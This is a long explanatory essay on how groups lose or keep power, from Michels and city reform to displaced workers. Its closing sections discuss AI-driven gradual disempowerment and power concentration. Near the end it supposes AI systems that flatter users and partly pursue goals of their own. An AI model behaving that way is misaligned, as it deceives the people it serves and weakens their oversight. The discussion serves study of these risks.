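Michels thought leaders could get their way by threatening to resign. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in Italy's parliament gave up their seats because party members disagreed with them about a general strike. Voters re-elected 21 of them. Michels saw this as proof that the party could not do without its leaders, but the voters may simply have agreed with the deputies about the strike.

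Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that professional officials tend to dominate large parties. The tendency also appears among volunteers. Shaw and Hill's *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (2014) used records from 683 large wikis, websites that volunteers write together, and found support for Michels's claim that a small group of early members takes control as an organization grows. But *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) found a more equal arrangement in Apache software projects, where ordinary participants had more rules to follow than administrators but not stricter ones.

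Michels called it a law that a few leaders come to control any large organization, but at least one large union was an exception. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman showed in *Union Democracy* (1956) that the American printers' union had two lasting parties, which regularly defeated each other in elections. Members could replace their leaders because an experienced opposition was ready to take over.

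### Why it is hard to start checking again

Suppose a minister makes decisions in a king's name. Let *p* be the share of decisions the king would reject if he understood them, and *L* the loss from each one. Let *s* be the chance that the king spots a bad decision when he checks it, and *c* the cost of his time. Checking is worthwhile if

*s* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

If 5 percent of decisions are bad, each bad decision costs $1,000, and the king spots 80 percent of the bad ones he checks, a check is worth $40 on average. He will check decisions if each check costs him $30. But as government becomes more complicated, checks take longer and the cost rises to $50, so he stops.

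After some years without practice, the king can spot only 40 percent of bad decisions. The minister then begins to favor his friends, and the share of bad decisions doubles to 10 percent. The king may not notice, because he no longer checks. Even if he does, checking a decision is still worth only $40, so he has no reason to start again. With his old skill, it would have been worth $80.

A ruler can avoid this trap by having others do some of the checking. Weber described how monarchs set experts against each other in councils, so that no single adviser controlled what the monarch heard.

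### Kings and their ministers

Otto von Bismarck, who was chancellor of Germany from 1871, repeatedly offered to resign when Emperor William I resisted him. According to Michels, the emperor always gave in because he could not run the government himself. But William II, who came to the throne in 1888, forced Bismarck out two years later. Weber noted that monarchs could usually replace a troublesome official because others were waiting for promotion. The next chancellor still had to rely on the same civil service, so removing Bismarck did not make the emperor less dependent on officials.

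Some officials replaced their rulers. In the Frankish kingdom, which covered much of what is now France and western Germany, the kings' chief officials came to control the army and much of the royal land. One of them, Pepin, deposed the last king of the old dynasty in 751 and took the throne. Einhard wrote the best-known description of how helpless the old kings had become, but he worked for Pepin's son Charlemagne and had a reason to exaggerate.

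English kings lost power mainly through force and lack of money. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled during the revolution of 1688. Parliament then kept later monarchs dependent on regular grants of money. In 1834 William IV dismissed his ministers, but their replacements could not win a majority in the House of Commons, and he had to take the old ministers back within months. Unlike Bismarck, who had depended on the emperor's support, the ministers William dismissed had the support of Parliament.

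### City managers and citywide elections

Around 1900, voters in most large American cities chose their council members by ward, or neighborhood. Ward politicians found jobs for their supporters and helped immigrants deal with the authorities, and many took bribes. Reformers wanted smaller councils elected by the whole city, and some wanted a professional manager to run its departments.

The historian Samuel Hays doubted city reformers' claim that they were returning power to the people. In *The Politics of Reform in Municipal Government in the Progressive Era* (1964), he found that the leading reformers in Pittsburgh were mostly wealthy businessmen and professionals. One reform group argued that laborers and low-skilled mill workers did not have enough education or business training to run schools. In 1911 Pittsburgh replaced its large ward-based council with nine members elected citywide.

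Citywide elections made it harder for a minority to win any seats. According to the historian James Weinstein, Socialists in Dayton, Ohio, won about 25 percent of the vote in 1911 and elected two ward councilmen. Dayton then adopted a city manager and a commission elected citywide. In 1917 the Socialists won about 44 percent of the vote but no seats.

Reform also improved some services. The economist James Rauch found in *Bureaucracy, Infrastructure, and Economic Growth* (1995) that cities spent a larger share of their budgets on long-term projects such as roads and sewers after they began hiring by merit. Ward politicians had less reason than officials hired by merit to pay for a sewer that might not be finished before the next election.

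Merit hiring did not require citywide elections, and white majorities later used election rules to limit Black representation. In *Electoral Rules and Minority Representation in U.S. Cities*, Trebbi, Aghion and Alesina (2008) studied how Southern cities reacted to the Voting Rights Act of 1965. They argue that white majorities preferred citywide elections where the Black minority was small and separate districts where it was close to half the population.

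An example with invented numbers shows why. A city has three districts with 1,000 voters each, and everyone votes along racial lines. Two districts each have 700 white voters and 300 Black voters, and the third is all white. Up to 1,500 more Black voters are about to register, split evenly between the two mixed districts, and every total up to 1,500 is equally likely. In a citywide election, Black voters would need more than 1,800 new voters to win, so white voters would keep all three seats. With separate districts, they would need just over 800, so white voters would have a 47 percent chance of losing two seats.

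If Black voters are already 45 percent of the total, with 675 in each of the same two districts, they need only 300 new voters to win a citywide election. White voters then have an 80 percent chance of losing all three seats. With separate districts, they are certain to lose two seats and keep one, so they lose less on average. Trebbi and colleagues report that records from American cities between 1930 and 2000 fit this pattern.

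Minorities are still underrepresented on U.S. city councils. *Minority Underrepresentation in U.S. Cities* (Ricca and Trebbi, 2022) used data on 7,687 cities from 1981 onward and found that the minority share of council seats was, on average, about 8.4 percentage points below the minority share of the voting-age population. The largest gap was 6 to 10 points wider in cities with citywide elections.

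Federal supervision had limited this. Until 2013, places with a record of discrimination needed federal approval to change their voting rules, and minorities in those places were better represented than elsewhere. After the Supreme Court ended the requirement, that advantage disappeared. But citywide elections generally lead to more women on city councils, according to a University of Houston paper.

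### Why juries decide fewer cases

Juries let ordinary people make decisions that trained judges could make. In the 1730s, London's main criminal court could hear 12 to 20 jury trials a day, according to the legal historian John Langbein's *Torture and Plea Bargaining* (1978). As lawyers took a larger part and the rules of evidence grew, trials became much longer and more expensive. American prosecutors increasingly offered defendants lighter punishment for pleading guilty.

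By 2012, about 97 percent of federal convictions came from guilty pleas. Most of these defendants were probably guilty, but prosecutors' plea offers can be hard to refuse. In the 1970s, Kentucky prosecutors offered Paul Hayes five years in prison if he pleaded guilty to forging a check for $88.30. When he refused, they charged him under a law for repeat offenders, and he received a life sentence. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 1978.

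Guilty pleas replaced juries mainly because they were faster, not because judges made much better decisions than jurors. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases. The judges agreed with the jury about three-quarters of the time, and when they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Guilty pleas also gave more power to prosecutors than to judges.

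Speed is also the main argument for limiting juries in Britain. In December 2025, the government proposed that judges in England and Wales should decide many cases alone if the likely sentence was three years or less. It wanted to reduce a backlog of nearly 80,000 cases.

People may also become less involved in politics when they stop serving on juries. John Gastil and colleagues compared court and voting records for *The Jury and Democracy* (2010). They found that people who had rarely voted became somewhat more likely to vote after helping a criminal jury reach a verdict.

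### From members to mailing lists

The political scientist Theda Skocpol describes a similar loss of practice in *Diminished Democracy* (2003). From the nineteenth century to the 1950s, millions of Americans belonged to lodges, women's clubs, veterans' groups and other associations with local branches. Members elected officers, ran meetings and sent delegates to state and national conventions. One veterans' group, the American Legion, helped write the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for millions of veterans to attend college or learn a trade.

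From the 1960s on, new groups hired lawyers, researchers and fundraisers instead of building local branches. They could raise money by mail or from foundations, and Congress and federal agencies listened to their experts. A supporter might send $25 a year without ever meeting another member. In Hirschman's terms, such supporters have exit without much voice, since they can stop paying but usually can't vote the staff out.

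Skocpol argues that ordinary people lost influence and a place to learn how to organize. But many older associations had excluded Black people, and others had kept men and women apart. Some declined partly because younger Americans rejected those rules. Professional groups won important protections for consumers, disabled people and the environment. Their staff may have represented many people better than the older associations did, though those people had less control over the staff.

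### How legislatures keep control of officials

Elected politicians do not always serve the public better than permanent officials. Before 1883, most federal employees in the United States owed their jobs to a politician and could lose them when another party won. A law passed that year introduced hiring exams and protected some workers from political dismissal. Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu found in *Strengthening State Capacity* (2024) that post offices covered by the reform made fewer delivery errors. The improvement was greatest in election years, when other post offices replaced more of their staff.

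A legislature can control officials without knowing as much as they do. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators can write procedures that favor the outcomes they want. If an agency has to announce its plans and hear objections, the people affected can warn legislators before the agency acts. Legislators then need to examine only the decisions that cause complaints, which is much less work.

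The legislature can also decide who has to prove what. American drug companies must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. For most industrial chemicals, a 1976 law instead required the government to prove danger, and the government restricted very few. These rules let Congress influence thousands of later decisions without judging each drug or chemical itself.

These procedures can keep officials under control without giving every citizen an equal say, because they work best for people who can afford to use them. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) examined public comments on 40 federal rules and found that agencies were more likely to make changes that businesses wanted.

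### Taking power back from American agencies

Recent Supreme Court decisions have taken power from federal agencies. In June 2024 the court ended a forty-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. It also ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, must go before a jury to seek fines for fraud and can no longer use its in-house judges.

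The first decision gave judges more power over technical questions. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent gave the example of deciding when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein. Judges have less training in such questions than agency scientists, and they are harder for voters to remove than a president, who appoints agency heads.

The president gained more direct control over agencies in 2026. Donald Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, over policy differences, although a 1914 law allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On June 29 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 decision. The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court expands presidential power by allowing firing of trade commissioner* (2026) reports that officials at more than two dozen other agencies have similar protection. Most of these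 officials can probably no longer rely on it.

Supporters of the ruling argue that voters can hold officials to account only if the elected president can fire those officials. But Congress may have given these agencies broad powers because the president could not fully control them. The ruling left the powers in place and removed the limit on the president's control, so Congress lost influence even though it had created the agencies.

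Firing officials can also stop an agency from working. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board no longer had the three members it needed to decide cases. It could not decide cases for most of the year, which left many disputes between workers and employers unresolved.

On the same day as the Slaughter decision, the court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Independence helps a central bank keep a commitment to low inflation, because a president who promises low inflation may still want cheaper loans before an election. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Countries whose voters strongly dislike inflation may also be more willing to make their central banks independent, so independence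 may not explain the whole difference.

Congress can still limit presidential control over other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. Either rule could give the minority party more influence, but it could also slow an agency down or leave it unable to act.

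Congress can also take back the powers it gave to agencies, which is fairly easy when the president agrees. A 1996 law lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by a simple majority if the president signs the measure. Congress had done so only once before 2017, then canceled 16 rules in two years while Republicans controlled both houses and the presidency.

A president is much less likely to sign a law that reduces his own power. If every member votes, Congress needs 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators to override his veto.

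## What helped displaced groups keep or regain influence?

A legislature that has given away power can still pass laws to recover it. Groups that lost their economic relevance usually had less to work with:

| Group | What it still held | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| English handloom weavers | The right to petition, but few votes | No minimum wage and no compensation |
| German craft masters | Local associations, conservative allies and, later, votes | New legal protection |
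| English farm laborers | Numbers and the ability to riot | A harsher Poor Law, then the vote 50 years later |
| Black farm workers in the American South | Churches, civil rights groups and relatives who could vote in the North | Federal protection of their right to vote |
| Great Lakes peoples after 1815 | Treaties, but little military power | Harsher treaties, though some tribes later won in court |
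| British landowners | Property and seats in the House of Lords | Time to move their money out of land |
| Irish landlords | Legal title and allies in government | A generous buyout |
| Samurai | Hereditary stipends and ties to the new rulers | Bonds and, for some, government posts |
| American factory workers | Votes in closely divided states | Tariffs, but few jobs |
| Farmers in rich countries | Land, strong lobbies and extra weight in elections | Continuing subsidies |

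Most of the groups that received money had property or a legal claim to an income. But such groups also tended to have powerful allies, so the table can't show which advantage mattered more.

### Organizing before the work disappears

In the 1950s, dockworkers on the American West Coast still moved most cargo by hand, and a strike could close every major port from San Diego to Seattle. Their union expected machines to replace much of this work. Marc Levinson describes in *The Box* (2006) how the union sold its consent to mechanization while employers still needed it.

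Under a 1960 agreement, dock employers could bring in new machines and use smaller crews. In return, they paid about $5 million a year into a fund and promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years on the docks received $7,920. Employers probably saved far more than they paid, and the guarantee didn't cover workers without full registration. Still, the registered men got much more than the handloom weavers, who asked Parliament for help when a strike would have cost employers little.

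People who organize after they have stopped working can succeed if current workers strike for them. By the 1960s, black lung, a disease caused by coal dust, had left thousands of Appalachian miners too ill to work. In February 1969, about 40,000 working miners in West Virginia went on strike until the state agreed to compensate victims of the disease. Congress created federal payments the same year. The strikers had their own reason to help, since they could also get the disease.

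Both groups worked in industries where a strike did a lot of damage. Early organization might have achieved less in a trade where employers could easily replace workers.

### When leaving helps those who stay

Suppose a town has 1,000 workers and jobs for 800. If 100 people leave, workers still outnumber jobs by 100, and employers have no reason to raise pay. If 300 leave, employers are short of 100 workers and have to compete for those who remain.

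More than a million people left Sweden between the mid-nineteenth century and 1930, mostly for the United States. Severe frosts in the 1860s drove more people abroad from areas near the emigration ports, where the journey was easier. Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz used this difference to study the effects of emigration in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019), and found that it led to more union members, more strikes and more votes for the left. A worker who lost his job for striking could follow his relatives to America, so he had less to fear from his employer.

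Massimo Anelli and Giovanni Peri found in *Does Emigration Delay Political Change?* (2017) that Italian towns that lost more people to emigration after the 2008 financial crisis had fewer young, female and college-educated politicians. Those who left seem to have been the people most likely to challenge the town's leaders.

Leaving is most likely to strengthen the members of a group who stay when employers still need them and they could credibly leave too. Those who leave can also help if they gain votes or money they can use on behalf of those at home, as Black migrants to Northern cities did.

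### Britain paid the slave owners

When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, it compensated the owners but not the people they had enslaved. According to Quartz, the government borrowed £20 million for this, about 40 percent of its yearly budget. Owners received an average of about £25 for each of the roughly 800,000 people freed. John Gladstone, a slave owner who had sat in Parliament, helped calculate the payments. A University College London project has documented awards to 46,000 slave owners, according to REF 2021, a British assessment of university research.

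Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* explains that most former slaves still had to work without pay for several years as "apprentices". Field workers owed their former owners up to 45 hours a week. The law required these apprenticeships until 1840, but protests in Britain and the Caribbean ended them two years early.

British law treated the enslaved as property, so it recognized the owners' loss but gave the enslaved no claim for years of stolen work. Owners could also prove what they had held. The National Archives' *1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* describes the registers and claim forms that recorded each payment. Irish landlords and samurai likewise gave up something the state had already recorded and valued.

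However, a recognized claim wasn't enough without power. American law had protected slave owners' property too. When Congress abolished slavery in Washington, D.C., in 1862, it paid loyal owners up to $300 for each person freed, partly to keep the slave states that had not joined the rebellion on its side. After the South lost the Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment (1868) banned compensating owners for freed slaves. Britain had paid its slave owners while they could still obstruct abolition in Parliament and in the colonies.

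### Workers got a promise, and coal companies got a contract

American workers who lost their jobs to imports had no property claim, but their unions won them a legal right to aid. The head of the steelworkers' union proposed a program for these workers in 1954, according to Aho and Bayard's *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1984). Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to secure labor's support for trade talks. The program offered retraining and longer unemployment payments. One of its goals, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980), was to "bleed political pressure for protectionism".

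The government got its trade talks, but the program approved no groups of workers until 1969 because workers had to prove that tariff cuts had caused their job losses. Congress loosened the rules in 1974.

Evaluations of the program have produced different results. A 2012 study for the Department of Labor found that participants still earned less than similar workers four years later. Workers who signed up may have had worse prospects to begin with, and training kept them out of work for a while. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022) used a better comparison. Some government investigators approved more applications than others, and cases were assigned to them almost at random. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers whose applications were denied, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period.

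Trade Adjustment Assistance seems to have helped the workers it reached, but it depended on Congress to keep renewing it, and its authority to approve new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) lists commitment, speed and agency as its three principles for future programs.

Germany's coal companies got firmer terms when the government decided to end coal power by 2038. DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* (2023) reports that RWE, which agreed to close its plants by 2030, will receive €2.6 billion. LEAG, which operates in eastern Germany, can receive up to €1.75 billion. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, LEAG's compensation covers lost profits and the cost of supporting employees who need new work.

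Germany's coal companies owned their plants and could sue. The state had already agreed to pay about €2.4 billion to settle claims over its exit from nuclear power, and the coal companies gave up their right to sue in return for payment. Rising carbon prices might have made some of their plants unprofitable anyway, so the state could be paying for profits they would never have made. A formula determines how much LEAG, one of the companies, receives for lost profits.

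Coal workers also did better than most displaced workers. Their unions had seats on the commission that planned the coal phase-out, and older employees can receive payments for up to five years until they retire. The government also promised coal regions up to €40 billion.

### How a treaty won half the salmon

In 1854 and 1855, tribes in what is now Washington State gave up most of their land in treaties but kept the right to fish in their usual places "in common with all citizens of the Territory". The Spokesman-Review's *How the Boldt decision 50 years ago remade Pacific Northwest fishing* (2024) calls this "an easy give" for the American negotiators, because settlers wanted land and the fish seemed inexhaustible.

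Canneries changed that from the 1870s. Commercial boats caught most of the salmon before they reached the rivers where the tribes fished, and the state arrested tribal members who broke its rules. By the early 1970s the tribes took only about 5 percent of the catch, according to *Words 'in common with' pivotal to Judge Boldt ruling* in the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound.

In 1964, activists began holding "fish-ins", in which they fished openly and invited arrest in front of reporters. Police used tear gas to clear a fishing camp on the Puyallup River in September 1970. The gas also hit Stan Pitkin, the chief federal prosecutor for the area. Nine days later he sued the state on the tribes' behalf.

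Judge George Boldt ruled in February 1974 that the tribes could take up to half of the harvestable fish, meaning those not needed for breeding, although tribal members made up less than 1 percent of the state's population.

The U.S. Supreme Court largely upheld the ruling in 1979, though three of the nine justices thought the treaties guaranteed only access to the fishing places, not a fixed share of the catch. The Court had long treated such treaties as contracts between nations and interpreted them as the tribes would have understood them. In 1905, it had ruled that a landowner could not use his property rights to shut the Yakima out of a fishing place.

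Washington State's supreme court barred the fisheries department from following Boldt's order, another state department refused to obey it, and many non-Native fishermen ignored the new limits. Boldt took control of the fishery himself, and federal officials issued thousands of citations. State resistance eased after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, and the federal government helped by buying boats and licenses from fishermen who wanted to quit.

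The federal government enforced these fishing rights, unlike the bison-hunting rights it had let hunters destroy a century earlier. But enforcement could not guarantee enough fish. Salmon have declined so much that tribes around Puget Sound now catch fewer than they did before 1974. If only 5,000 fish were available, a half share would be 2,500, which is less than 5 percent of the earlier 60,000.

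### Native title in Australia

Australia's Indigenous peoples had no such treaties. British colonists had treated the continent as *terra nullius*, land belonging to nobody. In 1982 Eddie Mabo and four other Meriam people from the Murray Islands, off Queensland, asked the courts to recognize their ownership.

Queensland passed a law in 1985 to cancel the Meriam people's claim to their islands. Three years later, Australia's High Court struck it down by four votes to three because it conflicted with a federal law against racial discrimination. In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), six of the court's seven judges decided that the Meriam people still had rights to the islands under their own traditional law. Justice Gerard Brennan wrote that the fiction of empty land had "no place in the contemporary law of this country", according to the Australian Constitution Centre's *High Court overturns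 200 years of common law*.

The decision threatened existing owners much less than Boldt's had threatened commercial fishermen. Native title did not survive where the government had granted conflicting rights in the land to someone else. In 1993 Parliament passed a law that let Indigenous people elsewhere claim land the government had not granted away. The law also protected existing titles that the ruling had put in doubt. When the court decided in 1996 that native title could survive on some land leased to ranchers, Parliament responded in 1998 by weakening native title.

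The Meriam people could win their land claim partly because they had never left their islands. The system was meant to recognize old rights, but it gave the least to some of the most dispossessed people, including the Yorta Yorta. Mail & Guardian's *Land case dashes Aboriginal hopes* (2002) reports that the Yorta Yorta claimed about 2,000 square kilometers along the Murray River, from which settlers had expelled most of their ancestors in the mid-nineteenth century. A judge found that the "tide of history" had washed away their traditional laws and customs, and they lost their final appeal in 2002.

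### Allies, luck and missing records

Powerful allies often had their own reasons to help. President Kennedy wanted union support for trade talks, and German conservatives wanted craft masters' votes. President Nixon had announced a policy of tribal self-determination two months before Pitkin sued Washington State.

The Washington tribes did not depend entirely on such allies to keep their gains, because their right let them act for themselves. In 1989 they went back to court to claim shellfish, and the federal government joined their case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Washington*, they won the right to half the harvest from natural beds. Workers who relied on Trade Adjustment Assistance had no similar way to make Congress renew it.

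The timing of the Washington case depended less on luck than Pitkin's story suggests. Federal lawyers had already sued Oregon over tribal fishing in 1968, and a judge there had ruled that tribes must receive a fair share, so a similar case would probably have followed even if Pitkin had stayed away from the raid. The tribes were luckier in the 1850s, when negotiators thought fish were too plentiful to fight over.

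Surviving records also make success look more common than it was. Suppose 40 displaced groups organized and 10 regained influence. If historians have records of all 10 successes but only 10 of the 30 failures, organization will appear to have worked half the time instead of a quarter of the time.

Courts can favor surviving groups in the same way. In 1979 Boldt denied treaty fishing rights to the Duwamish, Samish, Snohomish, Snoqualmie and Steilacoom. According to Alexi, a legal research site, an appeals court held in 1981 that descendants could use treaty rights only if their group had "maintained an organized tribal structure". Settlement had scattered many of these tribes' families, and some had never received a reservation where they could stay together.

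## Where does AI differ from these cases?

The displaced groups in these cases lived in societies that still needed other people's work. If AI could do nearly everything people do, including police work and government, societies might stop needing human work.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also can't run without people's work, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative.

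If AI replaced most human work, people would have less influence as workers and as consumers. Strikers couldn't stop production, and people without wages would have less to spend. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because companies and governments would adopt AI to keep up with their rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution can make up for another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for money, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies could also spend their profits lobbying for lower taxes.

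People might be richer than they are today while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse outcome, they could not afford enough land, energy or food because businesses run by AI would outbid them.

How well institutions treat people does not always depend on whether they need their work. Estonian lords and Leopold's agents needed workers but treated them brutally, while pensioners receive generous support after they stop working. The argument therefore depends on how much of people's present influence comes from their work, and how much comes from votes and laws that could remain after their work is no longer needed.

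### From oil to AI

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) extend the theory of oil states to AI, arguing that once AI produces most of the income of governments and companies, neither will have much reason to invest in people. Schools, for example, raise a government's future revenue only if graduates do work that it can tax. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country. A large rise in that share, toward the 75 percent that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, would be a sign that governments' incentive to invest in people had begun to weaken.

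AI would probably reduce people's economic and political relevance more than oil has. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, army and ministries, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could replace many of those people, and it would keep improving rather than run out.

Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers facing a credible threat of revolt build welfare states.

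Drago and Laine do not expect the threat of revolt to protect people from a government rich in AI. Rulers could withdraw the benefits later, and surveillance and armed drones could make a revolt hopeless. They think avoiding the curse probably requires democracy.

The comparison with oil works less well if many companies sell similar AI systems, because competition would push prices down and customers would receive much of the benefit. The intelligence curse therefore depends on whether a few companies or governments can control AI and charge far more than it costs to run.

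### Would people have other work to do?

English farm workers could move to factories, and American factory towns gained jobs in shops and clinics. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to leave workers fewer such alternatives. Calculators did the arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate. AI could do both, and so could become a general substitute for human labor, as later tractors were for horses.

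Wages might give little warning. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from work by economists, wages first rise because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete, when too many workers compete for too few tasks. Drago and Laine mention another version, in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls sharply and then levels off, and wages drop but later recover. The disagreement is about whether AI will eventually do every important task or whether some will always need people.

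By late 2026, AI had not caused a large rise in unemployment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent American graduates that summer. A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had reduced hiring. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, the hiring rate for young Canadians fell from 4 to 3.3 percent between late 2022 and mid-2026 in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs that AI could more easily take over. Economists at Anthropic interviewed staff at 58 American companies that buy its AI. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that only two had laid off workers because AI had eliminated a job entirely, but two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without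 AI. That fits Drago and Laine's prediction that companies will cut hiring before they fire workers, although one company's customers are not a representative sample.

Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects AI to disrupt one occupation after another over years or decades, without lasting mass unemployment. Slow change would give people time to adapt, but it could also make organizing harder, because at any moment most workers would still have jobs and would benefit from cheaper goods, as most British people did when the handloom weavers lost their trade.

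If AI replaced nearly all work, people would also have no place to move where their work was still needed. Black Southerners, by contrast, gained the vote by moving to cities where employers wanted workers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that AI will affect every country in the same way, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. If so, some countries could protect human work for longer than others. That would help only if they could do so without falling far behind the others and admitted people from elsewhere.

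### Soldiers and officials who could refuse

Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd joined the protesters they had orders to suppress, and the tsar abdicated within days. But a single refusal rarely stops a government. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government replaced him, and the army still suppressed the protests, killing hundreds of people and perhaps many more.

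A government that recruits its soldiers and police from the population can't harm that population too much without risking their loyalty. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this check on rulers, because a government with automated weapons and surveillance would need far fewer recruits.

AI systems could also refuse orders if their developers trained them to. But a ruler who controlled the training could remove that refusal from every copy at once, while a ruler facing disobedient soldiers has to persuade or replace large numbers of them. How much political power people lose depends on who controls the AI systems, and on whether courts or legislatures can stop that person from changing them.

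### Did democracy depend on needing people?

The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) that automation could remove the conditions that helped democracy spread. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred.

Building on Acemoglu and Robinson's work, Garfinkel suggests that industrialization made elites less afraid of voters, because a factory is harder to divide up than a landed estate and its owner benefits from educated workers. Industrialization also made refusing reform more dangerous, since strikes, city crowds and mass armies could do elites more harm. Automation would reverse both changes.

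Suppose that in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, poor people earn 50 a year under elite rule and could expect 60 after a revolution. If automated policing reduced the 60 to 45, they would have no reason to revolt, so the elite would have no reason to offer them payments or votes.

Garfinkel's rough guess was a 4-in-5 chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies a thousand years from now, assuming that people and states still existed. He names long trends that reversed, such as witch-hunting in Europe, and others that lasted, such as the spread of Christianity, but doesn't count how often each happens. His theory is also better at explaining why elites would stop extending the vote than how they would take it from people who already have it. His prediction depends on whether elites could do that without serious consequences for themselves.

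David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks liberal democracy spread because free and educated citizens made countries richer and stronger in war. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said Western states had treated people well "because they've needed us". If AI left 30 or 40 percent of people with nothing to do, he expects many would spend their time protesting. Governments that restricted the protesters might have an advantage over those that did not.

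Wiblin saw a tension in this, because people with more free time and help from AI would be better able to make trouble. Duvenaud answered that this was why governments would crack down. They would also have less reason to let people move freely, since nobody would have to get to work.

Duvenaud's prediction holds only if democracies survive mainly because they outcompete dictatorships. If courts, parties and voters' habits also sustain them, democracies could lose that advantage and still survive.

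### Votes, property and cheap compensation

Few handloom weavers could vote, and Black sharecroppers had lost their votes. People in today's democracies would face AI with votes and legal rights, and many also own a home or have pension savings. They would be the majority, so they wouldn't have to persuade others to care about a small trade. Voting is also much easier than going on strike.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while voters lost control of what governments do. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and decide how to apply them, much as kings relied on ministers whose work they could no longer check. How serious this is depends on whether voters and legislators can still tell when AI does these jobs badly.

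Economic growth could make it cheap to compensate workers for lost wages. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and pays 60 of it to workers. If AI raises output to 1,000 and wages fall to zero, replacing those wages would take 6 percent of output. Drago and Laine object that a country that taxed AI to support its people could fall behind countries that didn't. But OECD countries already spend about a fifth of their output on pensions, health care and other social programs, and much of that goes to people who no longer work. The objection is strongest if AI companies can easily move abroad to avoid the tax.

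Duvenaud worries more about a later stage, when there are so many machines that they compete with people for land and energy. A household that receives $100,000 a year might spend $10,000 of it on land and energy. If its income grows by 2 percent a year but those costs grow by 10 percent, the costs will exceed its whole income after about 31 years. A family that owned its land would gain from the higher price, so the outcome depends partly on who owns land when wages fall. Duvenaud admits that people might keep a small but sufficient share indefinitely.

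### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. It argues that if human labor became worthless, income would go to the people who own companies, land and computers. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could make so many copies that wages fell to the cost of running them, and governments could tax any earnings above that.

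The likely result would be extreme power for a small number of owners, executives and officials. If this group's AI systems were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what the group wanted and told it the truth, they could warn the group before it lost control. The group would also be small enough to reach agreements. According to a guess in the notes, everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

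Aligned AI could also help ordinary people. Everyone might have an AI adviser that reads every bill in parliament and argues for their interests. This would reduce the advantage that experts have over the people they serve, but good advice is useful only to someone with the power to act on it. An English farm laborer in 1830, for example, had no vote, and even the best lawyer in the country would not have changed that.

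The notes also describe how everyone could still lose power. About 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs might compete by selling systems that flatter their users and partly pursue goals of their own, and people might gradually accept this as normal. Which side of the dispute is right therefore depends on how well developers can align AI and how many companies and countries compete to build it. Whether or not the reply is right, people outside the small group of owners would lose influence.

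### Would people resist in time?

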